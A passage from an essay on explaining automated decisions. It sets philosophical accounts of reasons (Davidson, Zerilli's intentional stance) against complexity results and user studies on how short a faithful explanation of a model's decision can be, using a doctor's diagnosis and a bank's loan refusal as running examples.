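Philosophers of action, who study what it is to do something for a reason, give a different answer. They usually start from Donald Davidson's 1963 article *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, in which he argues that a person's reason for an action consists of something she wants or otherwise favours, together with a belief that the action would serve it. Someone flips a switch, for example, because he wants light and believes that the switch controls the lamp. Stating this reason shows why flipping the switch seemed worthwhile to him. Similarly, Mary's diagnosis makes sense from her own point of view because she wants to diagnose her patients correctly and believes that poor breathing at night indicates apnea. "He had bushy eyebrows" wouldn't make sense of her diagnosis in this way unless she also believed that eyebrows have something to do with apnea.

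Davidson also argued that a reason has to cause the action. People can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. So Mary's sincerity doesn't show that she decided because of Eric's breathing. If she in fact went by the eyebrows alone, then his breathing was a reason she had, but she did not decide for that reason. On Davidson's view, the eyebrows would not be her reason either, so her decision would have a cause but no reason of hers.

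Davidson later pointed out that even a want and a belief can cause an action in the wrong way. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip slips. His want and belief caused the fall, but he did not let go for that reason.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's later entry on reasons for action, Maria Alvarez distinguishes *motivating* reasons from explanatory and justifying ones. A motivating reason is a consideration that the person took to favour the action and acted on. Her example is Othello, who kills Desdemona. His jealousy explains the killing, but he does not treat it as a point in favour of killing her. He takes her supposed infidelity to count in favour, but since she was faithful, it does not justify the killing.

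In these terms, the eyebrows are an explanatory reason for Mary's diagnosis. Eric's breathing is her motivating reason if it moved her at all. It is also a justifying reason, whether or not it moved her, because it is a symptom of apnea. The diagnosis can therefore be medically sound even if an irrelevant factor led her to it.

This classification assumes that Mary has no belief about eyebrows, but she might have an unconscious one. Combined with her wish to diagnose correctly, it would meet Davidson's conditions for a reason, though a bad one that she would disown. One way to tell is to see whether the influence responds to evidence. If eyebrows stopped affecting Mary once she learned that they have nothing to do with apnea, they had been working like a premise in her reasoning. If they still affected her after she sincerely rejected the connection, the influence would look more like a reflex.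 The Board's experiment with plucked eyebrows can't distinguish these possibilities, because the diagnosis would change in either case.

The bank's secret postcode penalty is a different case because several people are involved. The software has no desires and so has no motivating reasons. Whoever added the penalty may have done so partly because they believed that borrowers in those districts default more often. The loan officer who reads "refused" off a screen never considered the postcode. "She was refused because of her postcode" can therefore be true even though the officer who refused her did not act on the postcode.

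### Rules that anyone can state and nobody can make sense of

Mary would at least recognise that eyebrows are irrelevant. Many factors are harder to judge, and for these Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people cannot work out in their heads how it would treat a given case. It is *nonintuitive* when people can identify the relationship on which it relies but can't sensibly explain why that relationship holds. They chose "nonintuitive" for cases where intuition offers no guidance, because to them "unintuitive" suggests a surprise that is easy to understand once someone explains it, and "counterintuitive" suggests the opposite of what one expected. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the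 fruit those people eat for breakfast.

Taylor described a real credit score that shows how simple such a rule can be. It awarded 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for between six months and 1 year 5 months, and 27 for between a year and a half and 3 years 5 months. The award stayed below 39 until seven and a half years. Anyone can read and apply this rule in a few seconds. Selbst and Barocas present it as an example of complexity, and the whole scoring system was complex, but the difficulty with the residence rule is that nobody can see why a newcomer should be a better risk than someone settled for three years.

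Suppose the bank had included these points on its short card, and the applicant scored −7 after seven months at her address. Two months earlier, she would have scored 9 points more, for a total of 2, and received the loan. The statement "you would have been accepted if you had applied in your fifth month" is true, faithful and short, and it passes Woodward's test. But she would probably still say that the bank had given her no reason.

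She could be wrong about that, because people who have just moved may have recently passed a landlord's checks or moved for a better job. Such stories are easy to come up with, which Selbst and Barocas see as one of the dangers of relying on them. They discuss an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies, which researchers found relied mainly on snow in the background. People readily explain that wolves live in snowy places, but an explanation for huskies in snow would have seemed just as good. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas remembered the finding but disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they looked it up.

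Intuition works well when people know enough about the subject. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model predicting complications of pneumonia had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Doctors could see that asthma itself wasn't protective. Asthmatic patients watched their breathing, came to hospital earlier, and got faster and more intensive treatment there. A hospital that sent them home because of the model's prediction would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk. Selbst and Barocas add that if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, even an expert could not have explained the relationship, but that alone would not justify dismissing it.

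People who rely on intuition need a default rule for relationships they can't make sense of, and Selbst and Barocas find that different groups choose opposite rules. The computer scientists they discuss look for relationships that are obviously wrong and keep the merely strange ones. Some legal scholars would exclude any that nobody can make sense of, at least when the model disadvantages a protected group. One of them, Pauline Kim, cites a study in which employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Installing a browser might be a sign of initiative, or the correlation might be an accident.

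Selbst and Barocas argue that restricting models to causes would not help either, because causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation. They suggest looking at records of how people developed the model, including the alternatives they rejected. This is close to Kroll's proposal and would help a refused applicant just as little.

Selbst and Barocas also say that a model must be understandable before it can be intuitive. That is true of the model as a whole, but each line of the 5,000-line card could make sense by itself even if nobody could understand the whole card. The residence rule is short but makes no sense, so Søgaard's thesis that size makes models opaque doesn't apply to it.

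### Explaining machines by their beliefs and goals

Zerilli thinks people already have a good way to explain decisions whose causes nobody can trace in full. When a council bans tall buildings, it tells residents that it believes the ban will protect local recreational facilities, which it wants to preserve. Residents can argue about that, and they don't ask for scans of the members' brains. Zerilli would explain neural networks' decisions in the same way, by stating what a network "believes" and what its goal is.

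Zerilli takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can calculate from its physics, reason from its design, or treat it as a rational agent and work out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the third the *intentional stance*. People playing a chess computer adopt it when they rank the computer's legal moves by how well each serves the goal of winning and expect it to play one of the best few. Zerilli argues that if talk of beliefs makes a machine's behaviour easier to predict, we need not settle what beliefs are. He doesn't claim that networks literally have them.

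For a network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, the beliefs would be the facts about the prisoner and the generalisations the network has learned. One of these might be "high risk if the offence is above 8 on a scale of 10 and the prisoner is over 21, otherwise low risk". Anyone who knows this rule can predict a low rating for an 18-year-old whose offence was a 7. Zerilli requires such an explanation to be short enough to grasp and to predict the system's behaviour much better than chance. If it meets both requirements, he thinks it may be highly idealised and need not describe what happens inside the network. He adds that it lets only people who know the field judge the decision. For example, the explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" shows anyone who knows about wolves that the classification is unjustified.

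But an explanation can predict well and still name the wrong factor, as in Rudin's example of using race to explain a model that doesn't use race. Zerilli grants that such an explanation is somewhat misleading, yet he considers it valuable as long as it predicts the scores accurately. Woodward's test exposes the mistake, because changing only a person's race in the records leaves the score the same. Zerilli says we must know that the cited factors were "in fact operative", but he then equates this with being able to predict the same outcome from them if events were replayed, a check that a correlated factor can pass without having operated.

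In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) had already raised another objection to an earlier version of the proposal. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures and relies on a quantity computed from the colours of four pixels, *x*₁⁷ · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅ / *x*₂³. Anyone can calculate it. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 2, *x*₄ is 3 and *x*₅ is 8, the result is 128 × 3 × 2 / 8, or 96. We can also say how each pixel affects the result. Doubling *x*₁, for example, multiplies it by 128. But no ordinary belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to the formula. Günther and Kasirzadeh call a system a *proper* black box when people have no access to its "reasons" in this sense. Researchers can approximate the formula in words, but then they can't check whether the words capture what the network computes.

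Zerilli could answer that an approximation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour. Günther and Kasirzadeh doubt that it will. Turning one pixel blue might change the network's answer for one picture and make no difference for the next, so a "belief" about blue pixels would not reliably predict what the network does. The disagreement is partly empirical, and the answer may differ from one network to another. Zerilli's proposal is useful only where short descriptions predict well, and he accepts that people need a deeper explanation where they don't.

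Attributing beliefs or intentions can also fit behaviour that has no reason behind it. Günther and Kasirzadeh describe people with coprolalia, an involuntary tendency to utter obscenities caused by a neurological disorder. An observer could attribute to such a patient an intention to insult people, and would predict the swearing quite well. We don't ordinarily do this once we know about the disorder, because attributing the intention adds no predictive power and misrepresents the patient. Attributing to Mary the belief that bushy eyebrows indicate apnea may likewise predict her diagnoses perfectly, even if she responds to the eyebrows by reflex. If we relied on the intentional stance alone, we would have to count every regular influence on a decision as something the decider believes.

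Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, are harsher about explanations that approximate a black box from outside. They call explainable AI "fool's gold" and would rather lawmakers consider models that people can interpret directly, even if these are sometimes less accurate. For a bank, that would mean using the short card and accepting any losses from predicting defaults less accurately.

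### Asking more of machines than of people

The earlier version of Zerilli's proposal is part of a wider argument that machines should not be held to a higher standard than people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) worry that critics hold automated decisions to an "unrealistically high standard" because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge or doctor can give practical reasons for a decision, but these reveal little about the brain processes behind it, and hunches that nobody can articulate also play a part. Zerilli and colleagues argue that since we accept practical reasons from people, we should accept the equivalent from machines instead of demanding an account of their "architectural innards".

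Mary's case supports their premise, as do experiments in which people misreported what influenced them. It less clearly supports their conclusion. Doctors' unconscious bias is a poor argument for letting banks be equally uninformative. If we have been trusting people's stated reasons too much, we could ask less of machines, but we could equally ask more of people. For example, hospitals could check whether diagnoses vary with patients' looks, and employers could remove names from applications.

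Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard with the case of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people after an automatic system pushed its nose down. In the language of the intentional stance, the system falsely believed that the plane was climbing and decided to correct this. That account omits the design fault. The system relied heavily on one sensor, and that sensor had failed. Designers need to know this to prevent another crash, and investigators need to know it to decide who is to blame.

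In a later article, Zerilli concedes part of this. He accepts that repairing a malfunction may take a detailed understanding of the system, and restricts his claim to judging whether a decision was justified. But someone first has to discover the malfunction. If the bank's software treats a blank entry as a missed payment, "the system believes that you missed two payments" will sound like an ordinary ground for refusal. The applicant could contest it only because she knows her own record. She would have little chance of noticing that the software had misread one of the 1,440 bank entries behind the twelve-step factor.

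Günther and Kasirzadeh also appeal to a principle that Zerilli and colleagues accept, that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. Engineers can usually inspect an algorithm's design, while nobody can yet read a person's intentions from the wiring of the brain, so the principle requires more transparency of algorithms than of people. Engineers can also redesign an algorithm much more easily than anyone can rewire Mary, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do. They also suggest, without developing the point, that privacy may justify the different standards, since people have a right not to have their minds searched and machines don't.

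They treat the higher standard as a default that other considerations can override, for example if it would block the use of a powerful but opaque system that could achieve a breakthrough. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a similar concern from a team of researchers. They warn that demanding more transparency from inscrutable but more accurate algorithms than from the less accurate people they would replace may harm social welfare. The magazine replies that "more accurate" is an important qualification that needs evidence in areas such as hiring, healthcare and punishment. The evidence would also have to address the objection being made. A bank may predict defaults better with a postcode penalty, but applicants can still object to the penalty.

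Günther and Kasirzadeh have the better argument about the availability of information. If a bank can rerun its program with one entry changed and a loan officer cannot rerun her own thinking, it makes little sense to excuse the bank because the officer can't do it. They are less convincing when they say that we can still explain proper black boxes at the level of design. For the dog detector, this would mean citing its layers, weights and formula. Such an explanation helps an engineer look for faults, but it helps a refused borrower no more than the printout of the bank's network did. She can reasonably ask more of the bank than of the officer, but she needs the results of rerunning the program on her own application rather than a list of weights.

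### What Eric and the borrower gain from the discovery

An investigator who knows only that loan refusals cluster in certain postcodes can predict who is likely to be refused next, which may help people decide where to apply. If the investigator also shows that the postcode itself lowers an applicant's score, a borrower refused in one of those postcodes knows one cause of her refusal.

Knowing the cause of the diagnosis gives Eric a reason to ask for a second opinion, but it doesn't tell him whether he has sleep apnea. He still has his symptoms, and another doctor may reach the same diagnosis from them alone. The Board also has a reason to re-examine Mary's other patients, especially those with bushy eyebrows and few symptoms.

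Both of them also have grounds for complaint, and a single factor can be enough to support one. In an example of Zerilli's, a risk tool links high criminality to a prisoner's Hispanic heritage and to a sibling's conviction for union picketing. A prisoner who knew this could contest his score without learning anything else about the tool. But the bank can't defend its decision by citing one proper factor, unless no improper factor changed the outcome. It can truthfully show the borrower that her missed payment counted, and that missed payments predict default, while also penalising her for her postcode. The borrower can also complain about the concealment, because she relied on a published card that was incomplete. Whether she can act on either complaint depends on what the law requires the bank to disclose.

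However, a hidden factor is not necessarily a bad one. Suppose the Board had found that Mary was unknowingly influenced by the thickness of her patients' necks. She would have been just as unable to mention this when Eric asked. But doctors recognise a thick neck as a risk factor for sleep apnea, so the discovery would have strengthened the case for her diagnosis. The Board would learn this from medical evidence about necks, because studying Mary could not show it.

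## Mathematical results on how short a true explanation can be

Eric could state his complaint about Mary in one sentence because it concerned a single factor. The applicant refused under the 5,000-line card has no single factor to name. The bank may have overlooked a short explanation, or none may exist. For simplified systems, computer scientists can prove whether a short explanation exists, but they must first decide what the explanation should contain.

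### Three lengths

Someone who asks for a short explanation may want a short rule that covers every case. They may instead want a short *sufficient reason* for their own case, which is a small set of inputs whose values fix the decision whatever the other inputs are. Or they may want a counterfactual, which changes as few inputs as possible to get a different decision. A system can have a short explanation of one kind but not of the others.

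Suppose a bank asks applicants 101 yes-or-no questions and accepts anyone with more yeses than noes. If an applicant answers yes to every question, any 51 of her answers guarantee acceptance, but 50 do not, because the other 51 could all have been no. There are about 2 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 51 answers from 101, and each gives an equally short reason for the decision. She would have to change 51 answers before the bank refused her.

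Now suppose the bank accepts anyone with an odd number of yeses, a rule mathematicians call parity. It accepts her again, since 101 is odd. But changing any one of her answers would have lost her the loan, so leaving one out makes the decision uncertain, and her only sufficient reason is the complete form.

| | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | One line | One line |
| Smallest sufficient reason | 51 answers | 101 answers |
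| Number of reasons that short | About 2 × 10²⁹ | 1 |
| Changes needed to reverse the decision | 51 | 1 |

A simple rule can therefore make decisions that have no short reason. Parity is tiny by any measure Søgaard would use, and anyone can state why it decides as it does, so it would be odd to call it opaque. But nobody can explain an acceptance by picking out a few answers that mattered.

Conversely, a very complex system can have short explanations for some of its decisions. A bank might refuse every bankrupt applicant and decide the rest by looking up their other 100 answers in a table with no pattern. The table would need about 10³⁰ lines, but "you are bankrupt" would be a complete sufficient reason for refusing a bankrupt applicant.

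Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals constrain each other. If changing certain inputs would reverse a decision, every sufficient reason must include at least one of them. On the bank's short card, changing any one of the three factors could have got the applicant the loan, so her smallest sufficient reason contains all three. The more factors there are that could each have reversed the refusal alone, the more the bank has to list to show that the refusal was guaranteed.

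### How hard it is to find the shortest reason

A short reason might exist without anyone being able to find it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how fast the work of finding explanations grows as models get larger in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. In their example, a journal rejects papers by machine, and the editor could explain a rejection to an author in three ways. The editor could say that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance, that any paper over 10 pages in a font below 11 points is rejected whatever else it contains, or that the journal accepts only 1 in 20 papers that don't cite it.

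Barceló and colleagues turn these into precise questions about models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Can changing at most *k* inputs reverse the decision? Is a proposed set of inputs a sufficient reason? Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* inputs? If we fix some inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance?

They compare three classes of model. Decision diagrams, which include decision trees, are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions in which branches may rejoin but no route repeats a question. Perceptrons are scorecards with a pass mark. Multilayer perceptrons are neural networks, here with ReLU units, which pass on a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with zero.

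The results use some standard classes of difficulty:

- **Polynomial time:** the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
- **NP-complete:** a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time, and most researchers believe there is none.
- **coNP-complete:** the mirror image, where a counterexample quickly proves that the answer is "no", but there is no known quick proof of a "yes".
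- **Σ₂ᵖ-complete:** even checking a proposed solution is generally a hard problem, so these problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones.
- **#P-complete:** the task is to count all the solutions, which researchers believe is harder still.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
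| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many completions lead to acceptance? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are never easier than scorecards or diagrams, which agrees with the common belief that networks are harder to interpret. The ranking of scorecards and diagrams depends on the question, since finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for scorecards and counting is easier for diagrams. Exact counting is as hard for scorecards as for networks, although a computer can efficiently approximate the count for a scorecard but not, under standard assumptions, for a network.

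The NP-complete entry for diagrams is surprising because the problem is NP-complete even for decision trees, the usual example of a transparent model. Anyone can follow a path through a tree, and the answers along it always form a sufficient reason. But some of those answers may have made no difference, and finding the smallest sufficient set can be very hard.

A smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a scorecard. We rank the applicant's answers by how strongly each supports the decision, then take them from the top until the remaining answers could no longer reverse it. Suppose each line of the 5,000-line card has a good and a bad answer that differ by a tenth of a point, and that the applicant at −7 gave 2,000 bad answers. The bank can leave out all her good answers, since changing those would only lower her total. It can also leave out any 69 bad answers, since changing those would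 add at most 6.9 points. The other 1,931 answers are a smallest sufficient reason. A computer can find them almost instantly, but listing them takes 39 pages.

So the table measures the work of finding an explanation, not its length. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they note that most definitions refer to people. Another of their results matches the common belief that deeper networks are harder to interpret than shallow ones. For networks with restricted weights, they show that finding the fewest changes is harder with 36 layers than with 6, if a widely held but unproved assumption about complexity classes is true.

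### Rewriting a network as a tree

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, argues that every neural network has an equivalent decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves this formally for ReLU networks. If every network has such a tree, the bank could apparently replace its network with a flowchart without losing anything.

The construction relies on each ReLU being either on, passing its total through, or off, giving zero. Once we know which units are on, only multiplication and addition remain, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The tree tests the units one at a time, and each leaf holds the formula for one pattern of on and off. Each unit doubles the number of branches, so four units give 16 leaves, and a first layer of 64 units alone gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ branches, which Aytekin calls intractable.

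Many of those branches are impossible. Aytekin trained a network with four such units (a variant of the ReLU that shrinks negative totals instead of replacing them with zero) to compute *x*² from *x*. Some of the 16 leaves required *x* to be below −1.16 but not below 0.32, and removing such contradictions left five. The smaller tree shows, for example, that the network computes 3.47*x* − 2.83 above *x* = 1. That gives 4.11 at *x* = 2, close to the correct 4, but 7.58 at *x* = 3, where the answer should be 9. The boundaries are also not symmetric around zero, so the network had not learned that *x* and −*x* have the same square.

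A large network probably won't shrink that far. If the activation functions are smooth curves rather than straight segments, the exact tree is infinitely wide even for a single unit, and Aytekin concedes that this may not be useful.

The questions in the tree are also complicated. Answering each one means checking whether a weighted sum of the inputs, often all of them, is above some value. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) developed a faster conversion method and describe the resulting trees as "possibly too complex to understand".

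The size of a tree for parity depends heavily on which questions it may contain. If each question is about one answer on the form, the tree needs 2¹⁰¹ leaves, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. If branches may rejoin, as in a decision diagram, 201 questions are enough, because the diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd. If a question may be about the total, such as "Are there more than 50 yeses?", a tree with 102 leaves is enough, and reaching a leaf takes at most seven questions.

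Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show that a network with *M* units can represent a tree with 2^*M* leaves. A network can thus be a very compact way to write a huge tree, and converting it to a tree loses that compactness.

The conversion still gives the refused applicant an exact scorecard for her case, found in her leaf, with no more lines than the form has entries. But the scorecard is valid only while the same units stay on. If one fewer missed payment would switch a unit, the scorecard may give the wrong result for that change. To state where it is valid, the bank would have to add the conditions along her path, potentially one for every unit.

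### Error plus length

The bank could drop those conditions and accept that its explanation will sometimes be wrong. Monke and colleagues cite a survey of desirable properties of explanations that notes a conflict between completeness and compactness. We can write the choice as a minimisation: among all possible explanations *E*, pick the one with the smallest value of

error(*E*) + λ × length(*E*).

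Here error(*E*) is how often the explanation gives a different answer from the system, and λ (lambda) is how much error we would tolerate to make the explanation one unit shorter. When λ is zero, we accept only an explanation without errors. As λ rises, we prefer shorter, less faithful explanations.

Suppose all patterns of answers on the 101-question form are equally likely, and an explanation's length is the number of answers it mentions. Given 25 answers, the best guess about a majority decision is the majority answer among those 25. For parity, knowing fewer than all 101 answers doesn't help in guessing the decision.

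| Answers mentioned | Error for majority | Error for parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 50% |
| 25 | About 33% | 50% |
| 51 | About 25% | 50% |
| 101 | 0% | 0% |

If mentioning each answer is as bad as 0.1 percentage points of error, the complete list is the best of these options for both rules. If it is as bad as a full point, the best option is to mention one answer for majority, and to mention none and toss a coin for parity. An explanation can be a useful compromise only when error falls gradually as the explanation gets longer, as it does for majority.

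The mathematics doesn't determine how to measure length or what λ should be, which depends on the reader and the stakes. If length is counted in words, "the number of yeses is odd" is a short and perfectly faithful explanation.

How error is measured matters just as much. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) studied how well networks with one hidden layer can imitate a tree that accepts everything inside a box and rejects everything outside it. His measure of complexity is, roughly, how sharply a function bends. By this measure, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the box is infinitely complex, even though the tree may need only a few questions. Kumar proves that a smooth score with finite complexity can reproduce the tree's yes-or-no answers exactly. But if the score must also stay close to the tree's 0 or 1, greater accuracy requires greater complexity.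 A bank could therefore have a simple substitute that matches every decision its model makes but gives badly wrong estimates of how close each applicant was to the cutoff.

### What the popular methods can establish

A bank that wants to explain a network will probably use an *attribution* method, which scores each input for its contribution to the decision. One of the most popular is SHAP, which is based on Shapley values from game theory. It compares the model's average output with and without knowing an input's value, then averages this difference over all the sets of other inputs that might already be known. With *p* inputs there are 2^*p* sets. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general (at least as hard as any problem in NP), though a polynomial-time method exists for decision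 trees and collections of trees.

Even exact SHAP scores can leave out what an applicant wants to know. Under both majority and parity, the bank accepts half of all possible forms, so the average output is 0.5 if acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0. SHAP scores add up to the actual output minus this average. For the applicant who answered yes 101 times, that difference is 0.5. Both rules treat all the answers alike, so each answer gets the same score under either rule, 0.5/101, or about 0.005. She therefore cannot tell from the scores whether changing one answer would have led to a rejection or whether it would have taken 51 changes.

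*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews many more cases in which SHAP scores mislead, including some with smooth models, and argues that the method's popularity does not make it rigorous.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Eric Günther (not Kasirzadeh's co-author), Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with every system a bank might be using, given what we already know about it. Learning the decision in one case rules out some candidates, and an explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining candidates are, as a group, less able to fit random data, a standard measure of a group's complexity.

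If we know that a system is linear, we can work out the whole function from its slope and output at one point. But if the function may have tiny steep ripples, the slope at a point may reflect only a ripple, and we learn nothing from it about the rest of the function. Günther and colleagues prove that slopes and counterfactuals are uninformative when the system could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP scores are uninformative when it could be any decision tree. SHAP scores become informative if we know that the tree is shallow, and counterfactuals do if we know that the output cannot change too abruptly. A bank could therefore make its explanations more useful by also disclosing such a limit on its system, or by guaranteeing that an explanation given to one applicant is valid for all sufficiently similar applicants.

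This standard is demanding for someone concerned with only one loan. "You would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment" may be true and exactly what she wanted to know, even if it reveals almost nothing about the bank's system in general. The theorem matters more to an auditor who hopes to use the bank's explanations to individuals to learn how it treats everyone.

The applicant may also want to show that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that common explanations give her little help, even when she has sound intuitions about lending. The card based on the logistic map accepted a debt ratio of 51% and refused 52%. If applicants that similar should get the same answer, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but the mistake could be the other person's acceptance. Freiesleben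 and colleagues reach similar conclusions about LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs near one case, and about anchors, which are conditions under which the decision nearly always stays the same. Anchors are therefore approximate, local sufficient reasons. If any of these explanations conflicts with sound intuitions, this shows at most that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the applicant's case.

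Suppose a bank could have trained 100 equally good networks on the same records, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would accept her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the networks are wrong about her, so if the bank in effect picked one at random, it had at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one. This counts against the bank's procedure, but it doesn't show that the 70 are wrong. She has a stronger case if she can prove that an entry in her data was false and that the model accepts her once the bank corrects it. For that, she needs to see her data and have the model rerun, but she doesn't need anyone to explain how the model works.

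Equally good models can also rely on different factors. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports an experiment with 93,510 comparisons between explanations. Among pairs of models that gave the same prediction, 76.8% differed on at least one of the three inputs with the largest SHAP scores. One model's explanation might cite marital status and another's age or sex, and each can be faithful to its own model. But an applicant who reads one of them learns about the model the bank happened to choose, and perhaps little about what makes people repay loans.

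### Worst cases and actual models

Barceló and colleagues' results describe how worst-case difficulty grows across a whole class of models, so they do not show that any particular network is hard to explain. If a bank's form has 20 yes-or-no questions, a computer can run the network on every possible form and then answer the researchers' questions about explanations by search, however many units the network has. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for features of models that better predict difficulty in practice.

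We may also not need to find the shortest reason. We can start with all the applicant's answers and try removing them one at a time, leaving each one out if the rest still guarantee the decision. No answer can be removed from the resulting reason, though a shorter reason may exist. This procedure takes polynomial time for a decision tree, but each check can be hard for a neural network, though not necessarily for the networks that banks actually train.

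The decision tree equivalent to a neural network may have too many leaves to print, even if customers reach only a few of them. A bank with 200,000 past applicants has used at most 200,000 leaves, and Aytekin suggests removing those that no data reach if the application allows it. The remaining tree would match the network on every past case, but it would not be guaranteed to match on a new applicant whose data led to a removed leaf.

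The definition of a sufficient reason can make explanations longer than they need to be, because it allows for every combination of inputs, including impossible ones. On the bank's short card, the refused applicant's reason had to include her four years in the job, since eight years would have got her the loan. But if she is 20, she cannot have been in the job for eight years, so her two missed payments and debt ratio of 35 guarantee the refusal by themselves, and the bank can leave out her employment.

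## Experiments on how long an explanation people can use

For the refused applicant on the 5,000-line card, even a smallest sufficient reason took up 39 pages. Mathematics alone can't establish how much of that she could use, so researchers have tested what volunteers can do with explanations of different lengths. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two common tests. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and an explanation and predict the system's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and predict what the system would do if the input were changed. A borrower tries to do this when she wonders whether one fewer missed payment would have got her the loan.

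### Two lines, eight lines or none

The largest of these studies is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. One version of the model used only two factors. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000, so an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet came to $1,015,000. The other version added six more factors, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some people saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. The two versions were about equally accurate and, after rounding to the nearest $100,000, agreed on every apartment but one, so any difference in how the groups performed almost certainly came from how the researchers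 presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. People who saw the two-factor formula were best at guessing the predictions, and people who saw the eight-factor formula were worst, behind even those who saw no formula and had to generalise from examples. On ordinary apartments, the eight-factor group's own price estimates were also the furthest from both the model's predictions and the real prices. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to a tenth, found the same pattern.

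A complete and faithful list of factors can therefore stop helping people at only eight lines. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the comparison that singled out the eight-factor formula, and length may not be the only reason it did badly. The formula subtracted money for each additional room to correct for the bedrooms and bathrooms it had already counted, and people may have thought this was a mistake.

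People who had a model priced ordinary apartments better than people without one, though they would have done better still by copying its predictions. Those who saw the two-factor formula did not follow the model's advice more closely than those with the hidden eight-factor model. A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction from an estimate they had made before being introduced to the model. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway. The two groups again did not differ significantly, and calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference.

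The models' prices were far off for apartments with unusually many bathrooms. One real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, but the two-factor formula priced it at $1,190,000. People with a model overpriced it more than people without one, and those who could see a formula did worse than those who couldn't. The researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula priced at $1,516,000. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula corrected this price less than people who didn't.

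Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-factor model, they showed half the participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula corrected the price less, as in an earlier experiment. Seeing the formula made no significant difference when people got the message, or in the third experiment, where everyone had studied the apartments before seeing the model. A loan officer checking the arithmetic on the bank's short card might likewise overlook a clerk's typing error in the applicant's record.

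### Lines to search and lines to add

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the kind of complexity as well as the amount. They invented rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each line listed conditions, such as rain and a grumpy alien, and the kinds of food or medicine that suited them. Participants had to make a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing a condition would change whether the recommendation was right. The table shows how much longer correct answers took with each addition. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions.

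| Change to the rules | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds |
| Defining the concepts separately, under names, instead of spelling them out in each line | 8 to 13 seconds |
| Repeating the conditions in one more line | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not statistically significant) |

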